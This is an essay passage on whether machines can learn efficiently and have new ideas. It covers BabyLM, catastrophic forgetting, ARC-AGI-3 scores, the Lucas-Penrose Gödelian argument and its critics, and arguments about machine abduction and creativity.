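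In *BabyLM's First Constructions*, Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) examined whether models from the 2024 contest represented finer distinctions. "It was so hot that the road melted" and "I was so glad that the road was open" look alike, but the heat made the road melt, whereas the open road made the speaker glad. Rozner and colleagues found that the models represented many kinds of construction, including hard cases that look the same on the surface.

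Lukas Edman and Alexander Fraser won the 2025 prize for language tasks on 10 million words, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). Their model learned by filling in hidden words, and the training procedure adjusted which words to hide based on how well the model was predicting them. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new competition for 2026 in English, Dutch and Chinese.

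The contest is easier than childhood in some respects. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) points out that only 39% of the words in the first training sets came from sources that resemble what children hear, and the rest came from other good-quality text. The current rules let a model go through its text ten times and set no limit on computing. In 2024 the organisers found that entries using more computing tended to score higher.

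Work outside the contest also shows that computing can replace some data. In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford University estimated how well a model could do on 200 million tokens if computing were unlimited. They trained larger models on the same text many times, penalised large weights much more heavily than usual to stop the models from memorising it, and combined the predictions of several models. This worked as well as a standard method would with five times the data. The improvement is small compared with a factor of 300,000.

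### What evolution supplied

A network starts with random weights, so its training has to replace evolution as well as childhood. People often reply that this makes the comparison unfair. They are partly right, but evolution can't have supplied very much information. The human genome has about three billion pairs of DNA letters, which would fit in 750 megabytes, and most of them have nothing specifically to do with the brain. Genes can't specify all of a brain's synapses one by one, and they don't encode any English. A child must instead inherit something more like a compact set of instructions for growing a brain that learns well.

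The head start explains why children need so little data, but their efficiency is still impressive. The head start also gives engineers some reason for hope, because a description of a very efficient learner exists and is short enough to fit on a phone. But nobody knows how to write an equivalent program, and evolution's search for the instructions took an enormous amount of computation, according to the estimates above.

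It may be fairer to compare a child with a trained model that is given something new. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model's training data had included almost no Kalamang, but with this material it could translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later tested similar models and found that nearly all the benefit came from the example sentences rather than the book's explanations of the grammar.

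### The saxophone lesson

Gemini learned Kalamang from the book in its prompt. Its weights stayed the same, and the network calculated each word of its answer from input that included the book. This kind of learning is quick, but a prompt has a maximum length, and the model retains none of what it learned afterwards.

A developer can make the learning last by giving the model an external memory. The model writes notes to a file, and a program puts the useful ones into later prompts. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending him away at his first mistake, and giving the next student written instructions. No one would learn to play that way, however good the notes were. Hubert Dreyfus's experienced driver, who couldn't state the rule he drove by, would have the same trouble passing on his skill in writing.

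People keep a skill like this because practice changes the brain, and the equivalent for a model is to keep updating its weights. The main obstacle is that new learning tends to overwrite old. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2. By the time it had learned to add 2, it could no longer add 1. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it also happens in large models. When Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model some new facts in 2025 by updating all its weights, its score on general-knowledge questions fell by 89%. When they used their own method, which changed only the few weights most specific to the new facts, the model learned just as much and its score fell by 11%.

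In another 2025 experiment, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a model wrote its own notes on a passage and trained on them. It then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without access to the text, up from 33% before the training. But it gradually forgot earlier passages as it trained on new ones.

Some systems still update their weights successfully. In September 2025, the company Cursor described how, several times a day, it retrained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using people's reactions to earlier suggestions. Contestants in the ARC Prize, which the software engineer François Chollet co-founded, have gone further and trained models during the test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. With test-time training,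 a system trains briefly on the puzzle's examples before answering. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation, this method reached 53.5% on the original puzzles in 2024. On a harder set, the winning team used it to score 24% in 2025.

In December 2026 the foundation announced that Yi-Chia Chen had won with 91.25% on the harder set. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026) reports that her system used open-source AI and had no internet access. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) attributes the year's progress in the contest to symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test.

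These successes are narrow. Cursor's model keeps improving at one job, and a contest system can discard what it learned from one puzzle before it starts the next. A model that gained a year's experience from a year in an office, without forgetting anything important, would be a much greater achievement. Developers also have practical reasons to freeze a general-purpose model. If it kept learning, they would have to repeat their safety tests after every change, and malicious users could teach it bad habits. None of this limits what an algorithm can do, but it does mean that in 2026 the most capable models still rely mainly on prompts and notes for what they learn on the job.

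### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is probably the best test so far of whether a machine can observe and learn in an unfamiliar world. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test consists of small computer games, each with its own rules, and nobody tells the player the rules or how to win.

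At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It can press one of a few keys, undo its last move or, in some games, select a cell. It has to try things and watch what changes to find out what it controls, what the other objects do and what ends the level. The designers ruled out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so a player can't rely on knowing that a key opens a door. They allowed basic ideas such as objects, gravity and the difference between inside and outside. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers also checked that random moves would almost never solve a level after the first.

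The score measures how much experience the player needs. For each level, the foundation divides the number of moves a fairly good human player took by the number the machine took, and squares the result. A machine that takes twice as many moves as the person gets a quarter of the credit. Harder levels count for more.

At least some human testers solved each game the first time they played it, but not every tester succeeded. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%.

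When the test came out, the best model scored 0.5%. The table shows how quickly scores changed on games that developers could not see. The July results come from OpenAI and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The later results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and two articles by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

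| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | – |

In December Faisal gave a slightly higher figure for Fable 5.2 on the standard setup, 81.2%.

The adapted setup changes what the model remembers between moves. In the standard setup, a model can keep notes, but it loses the private reasoning behind its last move, and the oldest part of the game record disappears once the record grows too long. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh at every turn. The adapted setup keeps the reasoning and summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. With the model's weights unchanged, these two additions to its memory raised GPT-5.6 Sol's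 score on the public practice games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

People don't forget their plans after each move, so the adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison. The foundation now reports results from both setups. It values the standard one because that setup treats every company's model alike, and because the foundation thinks an AGI should be able to manage with its own notes.

With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. A trained model can therefore learn some new things from less experience than a person needs, although its training took vastly more. Guerzhoy mentions the computer scientist Judea Pearl's argument that language models can't reason about interventions, meaning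 what would happen if somebody acted on the world. A player that works out a game's rules by acting on it, and then plans with them, is doing at least a simple form of this reasoning.

GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect run cost $4,100, or roughly $75 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

A developer could also have prepared a model by training it on thousands of similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports a sign that this had happened with the earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the ARC code that assigns a number to each colour, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The private games were deliberately made different from the public ones, which makes such training less useful but doesn't rule it out.

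The games also leave out much of what learning from experience involves. Nothing changes while the player thinks, the same move in the same position always has the same effect, and every game has a definite way to win. Most games take a person only a few minutes, so the test can't show whether a machine would keep a skill for a year or could build on it over a career. ARC Prize does not consider GPT-6 Astra an AGI, and says the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The foundation is working on a fourth version for early 2027, which Faisal says will test whether machines can come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

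## Does Gödel's theorem show that insight is not computation?

Some thinkers believe that logic settled in 1931 whether machines can have new ideas. That year the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved that no fixed set of rules can yield every truth about whole numbers without also yielding falsehoods. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose concluded that people can see truths that no computer could reach. If they are right, better training and faster chips will never enable computers to reach those truths, because the limit is of the same kind as the halting problem.

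### A sentence with no proof

A formal system consists of a precise language, assumptions called axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The rules are exact, so a computer can check any proof. With unlimited time, it could also list everything the system can prove by checking every possible list of statements in turn. A system is consistent if it cannot prove both a statement and its opposite. Under the usual rules, anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove that 0 = 1.

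Gödel found a way for statements about numbers to describe proofs. He gave every statement and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores text as numbers. Whether one number is the code of a proof of a particular statement is then a matter of calculation. For any suitable system F, he constructed a statement G that is equivalent to "no number is the code of a proof in F of statement number g". The number g is G's own code, so G amounts to "this sentence has no proof in F". The argument then runs as follows:

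1. Suppose that F has a proof of G.
2. The proof has a code number, and F can confirm by calculation that this number codes a proof of G.
3. F can therefore prove that G has a proof, which is the opposite of G.
4. F can now prove both G and its opposite, so F is inconsistent.
5. If F is consistent, then, it has no proof of G.
6. G amounts to the statement that there is no such proof, so G is true.

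This is the main part of the first incompleteness theorem. Feferman (1995) explains in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* that the theorem holds for every system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic and has axioms and rules a computer could recognise. Adding G to the axioms doesn't complete the system, because the enlarged system has a new sentence of the same kind.

F can carry out most of this reasoning and prove "if F is consistent, then G is true". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which it can't do if it is consistent. So a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

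Penrose uses a version of the theorem about programs, with a proof much like the one for the halting problem. Suppose a program A takes another program and its input, and stops only if it establishes that the program would run forever on that input. If A is never wrong, a programmer can use it to write a program Q that runs forever, but for which A never stops. Anyone who trusts A can therefore conclude that Q runs forever, which A can't establish.

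### Lucas's game

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, turned the theorem into an argument that minds are not machines:

1. A machine has a definite set of operations and starting assumptions, so what it can produce as true corresponds to what some formal system can prove.
2. If that system is consistent and includes arithmetic, the machine cannot produce the system's Gödel sentence as true.
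3. A person can see that the sentence is true.
4. Therefore no machine can do everything a mind can do.

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel: A Retrospect*, Lucas (2003) explained that he used Gödel's theorem rather than Turing's halting theorem because Gödel's also raises the question of truth, although Turing's is easier to prove and applies directly to machines.

Alan Turing had already considered this kind of argument in 1950 and pointed out that each victory would be over one particular machine, with "no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines". Lucas answered that he didn't need to triumph over them all at once. He imagined a game in which an opponent proposes a machine as a model of the mind and Lucas finds its Gödel sentence. The opponent may add that sentence to the machine and try again, but the improved machine has its own Gödel sentence. A machine that automatically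 adds every sentence in the series has one too, because a finite rule generates the series and Lucas can take that rule into account.

The game gets harder for Lucas as it goes on. After infinitely many additions, the players have a new system to which they can make infinitely many more, and so on through larger and larger infinities. Each time, Lucas has to describe exactly where the series has got to. Feferman notes that no algorithm can do this for all the stages that matter. The statistician I. J. Good objected in the 1960s that people run out of descriptions too. Lucas's claim that the mind "can always go one better" is therefore an assumption about people that Gödel's theorem doesn't support.

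### Who can see that the system is consistent?

In 1960 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam made an objection to an earlier argument of this kind, and it also applies to Lucas's. A person can show only that if the system is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that too. To get further than the machine, a person has to know that the system is consistent.

It seems easy to see that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, since its axioms are plainly true of the whole numbers. A computer that uses the axioms of set theory can also prove that arithmetic is consistent, and then prove its Gödel sentence. Computers have checked complete proofs of Gödel's theorem since 1986, so they can carry out the reasoning itself too.

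For other systems, it is hard to see that the Gödel sentence is true. Suppose we add to ordinary arithmetic, as an axiom, Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is false, a long enough calculation would find a counterexample, which would contradict the new axiom. If it is true, all the axioms are true and the system is consistent. So to see that this system's Gödel sentence is true, a person would have to see that Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians had been trying to do that for more than two centuries when Lucas wrote.

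Lucas replied that people may use informal arguments for consistency, and that they have to assume their own consistency to think at all. He said that contradictions in human thought are mistakes, which people resolve to remove when they find them. But people can resolve to do this without knowing whether a particular system contains a contradiction. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common-sense thinking but turned out to be inconsistent.

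*Provability of Consistency* (November 2026) challenges the argument's claim about the limits of machines. It argues that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency in the sense that the mathematician David Hilbert originally intended, by showing for each derivation that it doesn't end in a contradiction. This doesn't require proving the single statement that Gödel used to express consistency. Machines could then verify the consistency of their own reasoning. Lucas could answer that people seem to grasp the single statement, which the system still can't prove, but his argument would then depend on which formulation of consistency people can see to be true.

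People also seem to have blind spots like the one Lucas found in machines. Daryl McCullough, a critic of Penrose, proposed the sentence "This sentence is not an unassailable belief of Roger Penrose." Penrose would make it false by holding it as an unassailable belief. Other people can see that it is true if they trust him never to hold a false belief so firmly. This shows only that someone who trusts a reasoner from outside can sometimes draw a conclusion that the reasoner can't, not that other people are generally superior to Penrose. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), which relates limits on AI reasoning to Gödel's and Turing's theorems, says that it does not aim to separate AI from human reasoning.

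Penrose (1996), replying to critics, called sentences like McCullough's a travesty of his argument, which is about methods of proof that mathematicians share. This is a fair defence of Penrose, but it doesn't help Lucas, whose argument is a game between one mind and one machine.

### A machine that doesn't know its own program

Penrose's first version, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), is about the whole community of mathematicians:

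1. Suppose mathematicians decide what is true by following some algorithm.
2. They accept a proof only when they can see that its steps are right, so they could see that the algorithm is sound, meaning that it yields only truths.
3. They could then see that its Gödel sentence is true.
4. The algorithm can't yield that sentence.
5. Therefore mathematicians are not following the algorithm, whichever one it was.

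The philosopher Paul Benacerraf had found the gap in arguments of this kind in 1967. A person might be a machine without being able to find out which one. Given a printout of her own program, she might not recognise it or be able to tell that it is sound. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose therefore drew a narrower conclusion, that mathematicians do not use a *knowably* sound algorithm.

In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) accepts this narrower conclusion but sees no problem in it for AI researchers. If human reasoning is a sound formal system, Gödel's theorem gives us reason to expect that people can't prove it sound. They also couldn't identify the system by introspection. They might identify it by scanning brains, but that evidence would come from outside the system, and Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out a system learning about its own consistency from outside evidence.

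Penrose tried to close the gap by arguing that people could check any system that captured their reasoning. He thought its axioms would be obvious to them, and that they would be unlikely to rely on rules they found dubious. David Chalmers answered that a program that imitates a whole brain needn't have recognisable axioms and rules. It might be a huge network that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can translate any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the network.

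Penrose thought it far-fetched that such a program exists. Our ancestors had no use for advanced mathematics, so he doubted that natural selection could have produced an algorithm so good at it. He thought selection had favoured a general ability to understand, which he took to be non-computational. But unless one already accepts the Gödelian argument, that ability could also be an algorithm.

He also argued that even if no one could understand a robot's final program, its makers would know the procedures that had produced it, such as neural network training. They could in principle use those procedures to construct a formal system containing everything the robot would ever firmly assert. But knowing how a system was produced doesn't show that its assertions are true. Developers of language models know their training procedures in full and still can't guarantee that the models' answers will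 be correct.

### Mathematicians make mistakes

Gödel's theorem limits only consistent systems, and people contradict themselves. Turing remarked in 1950 that we give wrong answers too often to be very pleased when a machine gives one. A computer can follow its program perfectly and still print false statements. So a brain could be entirely computational without its beliefs forming a consistent system.

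Lucas thought people could not be truly inconsistent machines. Anything follows from a contradiction, so such a machine would assert anything, which people don't do. He thought a machine that made mistakes and corrected them would still be subject to Gödel's theorem.

That last claim is wrong if the machine may keep revising its answers. In 1965 E. Mark Gold and Putnam separately studied programs of this sort. For example, a program can test whether another program will ever stop by answering "never", running the other program, and changing the answer if that program stops. It revises each answer at most once, and the answer it settles on is always right. This includes its answers about the Gödel sentence of every consistent system, since each of these sentences amounts to a claim that some search for a proof never succeeds. The method does not solve the halting problem, because nobody can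 tell when an answer of "never" is final. It also isn't insight, but it shows that Lucas's reasoning fails for machines that revise their answers.

Penrose accepted that individual mathematicians make mistakes. His argument is about what they could see in principle, and he warned that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, all of science would collapse with it. He allowed that it may not seem unreasonable for real mathematicians to be computational while striving for an ideal beyond computation, but he asked how mere computers could have access to such an ideal. One simple answer is Gold and Putnam's kind of program, an ordinary program that can get closer and closer to the complete list of correct answers to the halting problem by correcting its mistakes, even though that list is uncomputable.

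### Penrose's new argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that most reviewers missed, although Penrose considered it central. It doesn't require anyone to examine a system and see that it is sound. In outline:

1. Suppose that a system F includes every method of proof open to people, or "I am F" for short.
2. Human methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra assumption "I am F". If that assumption is true, F′ is sound as well.
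4. So if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ can't prove it.
5. But I have just reached that sentence by reasoning from the assumption that I am F, which is exactly what F′ is supposed to be able to do.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Chalmers found this argument much better than the earlier ones. But he showed, using a suggestion from McCullough, that a similar contradiction follows without any assumption about computers. Suppose a thinker is certain that her beliefs are consistent, and she considers the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". If she believed it, she would notice that she did, and would then have contradictory beliefs. She is certain that she has none, so she concludes that she doesn't believe the sentence. But that conclusion is the sentence itself, so now she does believe it and has contradicted herself. Chalmers concluded that we may be sound,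 but that the mistake in the argument is to assume we can know this beyond doubt.

Penrose replied that the contradiction comes from letting the thinker have beliefs about everything. He restricts his argument to statements of the form "this computation never stops". An imaginary being that was always right about such statements could believe in its own soundness without contradiction, because "I do not believe this sentence" isn't one of them.

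However, if the thinker is a computer program, "I do not believe this sentence" becomes a statement that a computation never produces a particular result. The contradiction returns, and we can avoid it by rejecting either the assumption that she is a program or her certainty that she is sound. Penrose rejects the assumption that she is a program, but his argument gives no reason to reject that rather than her certainty.

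Penrose's reasoning also uses statements outside the restricted class, such as "I am F" and "F′ is sound". Peter Koellner argues in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018) that this reasoning needs a "type-free" notion of truth, one that applies even to sentences about truth. Such notions risk contradiction because they allow sentences like "this sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. Koellner worked out a system that handles type-free truth without contradiction, and found that Penrose's argument fails in it. Johannes Stern proved in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of the argument. He did find a theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but he considers the resulting argument implausible.

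Solomon Feferman found many technical errors in the logic of Penrose's book, though he didn't think they undermined its conclusions by themselves. His judgement of the Gödelian argument is telling because he agreed with Penrose that a computational model of the mind was extremely implausible. He said the argument did nothing to strengthen that opinion.

### What Gödel himself concluded

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture: either the human mind surpasses every machine, or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve. If the mind is equivalent to some sound machine, then that machine's Gödel sentence is true, but the machine can't prove it and so neither can we.

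*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018), also by Koellner, explains that the claim is only about the mathematical output of an idealised mind and an idealised machine, neither of which runs out of time or memory. Gödel hoped that every mathematical problem was solvable, so he favoured the view that the mind surpasses machines, but he did not think he had proved it. He accepted that there might be a theorem-proving machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition, and that people might even come across it without being able to prove it was sound.

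Lucas and Penrose need to rule out the alternative that some problems are unsolvable for humans. Penrose recalled that this possibility had disturbed him as a student, and that he was relieved when a lecture course convinced him that Gödel had not proved it. But Gödel had not disproved it either, and since human minds evolved on the savannah, it would not be surprising if some truths were beyond them.

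### Why Penrose looks for new physics

Penrose thinks the brain is a physical object, and he doesn't believe in a soul separate from the body. He also thinks a computer could simulate anything governed only by the known physical laws. He concludes that if mathematicians do something no computer can, their brains must be using a physical law that nobody has discovered.

Penrose looks for it where quantum mechanics and gravity have yet to be reconciled. A quantum system can be in a combination of states until a measurement leaves it in one of them, and physicists disagree about how this "collapse" happens. He proposes that gravity causes collapse by a process that no algorithm can reproduce. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he suggested that brains use this process in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

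In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the warmth of the brain would destroy such combined states in about 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas neurons take around a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed his assumptions and arrived at 10 to 100 microseconds. But even long-lived quantum states would not be enough to show that the brain does something uncomputable, since ordinary computers can simulate a quantum computer, however slowly. Penrose's argument requires the collapse itself to be uncomputable, and he admits that no one has yet discovered the theory this would need.

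The new physics would also have to be uncomputable in a useful way. Coin tosses follow no algorithm, but in 1956 Claude Shannon and colleagues proved that giving a computer a fair coin doesn't let it solve any definite problem that was previously uncomputable. To be useful, the new physics would have to favour true mathematical statements over false ones, and nobody has explained how a protein tube could do that.

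The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that no behaviour could ever reveal such a process, because everything a person says in a lifetime is finite and some program could print it. Penrose answered that the program would need an absurdly large store of prepared replies, and that whoever prepared them would need the understanding in question. This is a reasonable objection to programs that merely store replies, but it doesn't show that a program that works out its answers would fail.

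### Do people compute more than Turing machines?

Selmer Bringsjord, a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, argues that human minds perform hypercomputation, which means solving problems that no Turing machine can solve. In 2006 he and his colleagues based a new argument on the "busy beaver" game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó invented in 1962. Players look for the Turing machine that writes the most 1s on a blank tape and then stops, among all machines with a given number of states.

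| States | Most 1s |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 13 |
| 5 | 4,098 |

No algorithm can compute this value for every number of states, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. Bringsjord and colleagues argue that people who have found the answer for one number of states can, given enough time, find it for the next. An idealised person could then find all the answers, which no Turing machine can do.

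Bringsjord's argument is weak because it assumes that people can always get to the next answer. Mathematicians settled the case of four states by 1983 and the case of five only in 2024, when an international group of mostly amateur researchers did it with much help from computers. One known machine with 745 states searches for a contradiction in standard set theory and stops only if it finds one. Anyone who knew the answer for 745 states could work out whether this machine ever stops, and so whether set theory is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, set theory can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. People would need new axioms and a reason to trust them, and the argument assumes they will always find both.

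### "Non-algorithmic understanding" in physics

Physicist Mir Faizal, cosmologist Lawrence Krauss and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to physics in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, claiming that no algorithm could generate the universe. They treat a complete theory of quantum gravity as a formal system whose axioms are physical principles from which space and time follow. Such a theory would include arithmetic, so some truths would have no proof in it. They conclude that a full description of reality needs "non-algorithmic understanding", which they represent by adding to the theory a source of truths that no algorithm can list. A computer could not include this source, so they say that the universe can't be a simulation. Faizal's university, the University of British Columbia, called this mathematically proven in an announcement that appeared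 in Castanet's *UBCO study debunks the idea that the universe is a computer simulation*.

Redden replies in *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) that Faizal and Krauss confuse what a theory can prove with what its rules can produce. His example is the Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is alive or dead. A live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead one comes to life if exactly three are. No algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down, but any laptop can run the game, because the next step depends only on counting neighbours. The universe might likewise follow computable rules that leave some questions about its future undecidable. Redden argues that to show otherwise, physicists would have to find a process in nature that solves an uncomputable problem, which they have not done.

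Faizal and Krauss don't fill this gap with their physical examples. They cite proofs that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system of many particles will settle into thermal equilibrium. But cooling a cup of tea doesn't require solving the general problem. They also misstate a theorem of the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, writing that every sentence above a certain complexity is undecidable. The sentence stating that a random million-digit number equals itself is very complex, yet ordinary arithmetic easily proves it.

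The paper gives no independent support to Lucas and Penrose, because it cites their argument as the reason to believe that non-algorithmic understanding exists. Faizal and Krauss add the source of uncomputable truths to their theory by definition and then assume that nature contains it.

### If the argument worked

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas's argument succeeds, no machine could have the same cognitive abilities as a human, even in principle. If AGI means matching human abilities exactly, it would then be impossible on a computer.

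But the ability that machines would lack belongs to an idealised mathematician who never makes a mistake and has unlimited time. Suppose that a program equivalent to a human brain took one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, and that its Gödel sentence had to include the whole program. A real person reading 30 characters a second would need about 100,000 years to read that sentence before she could see that it was true.

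Nearly all the theorems that mathematicians care about have proofs in standard set theory, and a program that went through all possible proofs in order would eventually find them. It would be hopelessly slow, so the practical problem is to search well, and Gödel's theorem has no implications for that. A machine that was good at searching could find proofs that no human mathematician had been able to find, even if it couldn't prove that its own rules were consistent.

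Lucas accepted this. He wrote that machines might one day outdo minds in nearly every respect, and called the question they could not answer "rather niggling, even trivial". He also allowed that a sufficiently complicated machine might develop a mind of its own, though he would no longer have called it a machine.

Penrose goes further. He expects that sensitive enough questioning would, at least in most cases, expose a computer that lacks genuine understanding. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) accordingly groups the Gödelian argument with objections about what a machine can output rather than what it might feel. Penrose's view can therefore be tested against what machines do, and the proofs that AI systems found in 2026 count against it.

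## Have machines had new insights of their own?

Ada Lovelace doubted that a machine could have an idea, because she thought Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine could originate nothing. She thought people might still order it to do a great deal, and suggested that it could compose elaborate music if somebody expressed the rules of harmony in a suitable form. She couldn't test this because Babbage never finished building the machine.

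Turing answered Lovelace in 1950. If she meant that a machine can never do anything really new, he doubted that people could meet the same standard, since nobody can be certain that their original work didn't grow out of what they were taught. If she meant that a machine can never surprise anyone, he replied that machines often surprised him, mainly because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He expected critics to say that the surprise was a creative act of his own and no credit to the machine, but he said the same would be true of a surprise from a person or a book.

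Turing also traced the objection to the mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. A programmer can know all the rules of chess without knowing the best move. Lovelace was right that a computer carries out only the steps in its program, but the people who wrote the program may not know what those steps will produce. He also proposed building a machine that could learn like a child. He remarked that its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it, and developers of neural networks are now in that position.

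### Where do hypotheses come from?

In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson made the objection more precise, using the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference. Deduction is working out what follows from what one already knows, induction is generalising from examples, and abduction is looking for an explanation, as Dr. Conjectura did with her data. A man who finds his kitchen floor wet might guess that the dishwasher has leaked, although the wet floor doesn't logically imply it and he has never seen the dishwasher leak.

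Larson argues that older AI programs performed deduction, that machine learning performs induction, and that neither can be turned into abduction. He says nobody knows how to program abduction, so nobody knows how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He calls the belief that AGI is inevitable a myth, but he doesn't conclude that AGI is impossible.

Some programs do perform abduction in a narrow field. In 2009 Ross King and colleagues described Adam, a laboratory robot that proposed which genes produce certain enzymes in yeast, then ran experiments that confirmed several of its guesses. Larson could correctly answer that Adam chose among hypotheses of a kind its makers had prepared. But his argument has a larger gap, because a system trained by induction need not reason only by induction. Evolution worked by trial and error, and it produced people who can guess why a floor is wet.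 A machine can learn a skill without anyone knowing how to write it down, as with Hubert Dreyfus's experienced driver.

### The brothers who ignored the evidence

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who study management, argued in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that AI can't form a theory that contradicts its data. AI predicts from the past, they say, while people can believe something with little evidence and then run experiments to produce that evidence.

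Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. By 1903 many attempts had failed, the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal had died in a crash, and respected scientists thought flight was impossible or very far off. In October *The New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew ten weeks later. They had divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and had tested about 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel because they had found the published figures unreliable. Felin and Holweg think a system trained on the evidence of the time would have reached the same conclusion as the sceptics. They also imagine a language model trained on everything written up to 1633, and expect it would have rejected Galileo's claim that the Earth moves.

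There was also evidence that human flight was possible. Birds fly, Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides, and in 1896 an unpiloted steam-powered aeroplane had flown more than half a mile. A good predictor could have given these facts more weight than expert opinion. A language model also doesn't have to repeat the majority view, since it learns to continue both Galileo's arguments and his opponents'.

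Felin and Holweg's description fits models trained only to predict text better than it fits current ones. Since about 2024, developers have also trained models by letting them attempt problems with checkable answers and reinforcing whatever worked. This rewards a model for being right, even if most of the texts it has read are wrong. Some evidence about business ideas also conflicts with Felin and Holweg's view. In the same issue of *Strategy Science* as their article, Felipe Csaszar and colleagues reported that language models could generate and evaluate business strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors.

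### Why the year 2000 surprised nobody

David Deutsch's principle about simulating physical systems implies that a computer could do whatever a brain does, and he is confident that a program could be creative. But he doesn't think that machine learning, as usually understood, will produce one. In *Creative Blocks* (2012), he argues, following Karl Popper, that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then criticise their guesses. He regards induction, the idea that people derive theories from repeated observations, as a myth. For thousands of days he had seen calendars on which the year began with 19, but he wasn't surprised when it began with 20, because he knew how calendars work and so expected something he had never seen. He concludes that AGI requires a breakthrough in philosophy to explain how people create explanations.

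The AI researcher Ben Goertzel published a reply the same year. He blamed the lack of progress on slow hardware, little funding and the difficulty of combining many components into one system. He did not think researchers needed to wait for philosophers.

The calendar example is a good argument against a program that extends every surface pattern, but not against one that searches for a short rule that would produce the dates. The rule "add one each year" fits all the old calendars and predicts the year 2000. Deutsch might call this conjecture and criticism rather than induction. In that case, some machine learning is conjecture and criticism too, including training that keeps what works from a model's many attempts.

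At a public event in September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch whether a future model would convince him if it worked out quantum gravity and could explain which problem it had been working on and why. Deutsch said he thought it would.

### What would count as an insight?

A theory of quantum gravity is a very high standard, and few human beings would meet it. A more useful test would have four conditions:

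- The idea is new.
- It is correct.
- It was not in the machine's training data or instructions.
- The machine did more than try every possibility.

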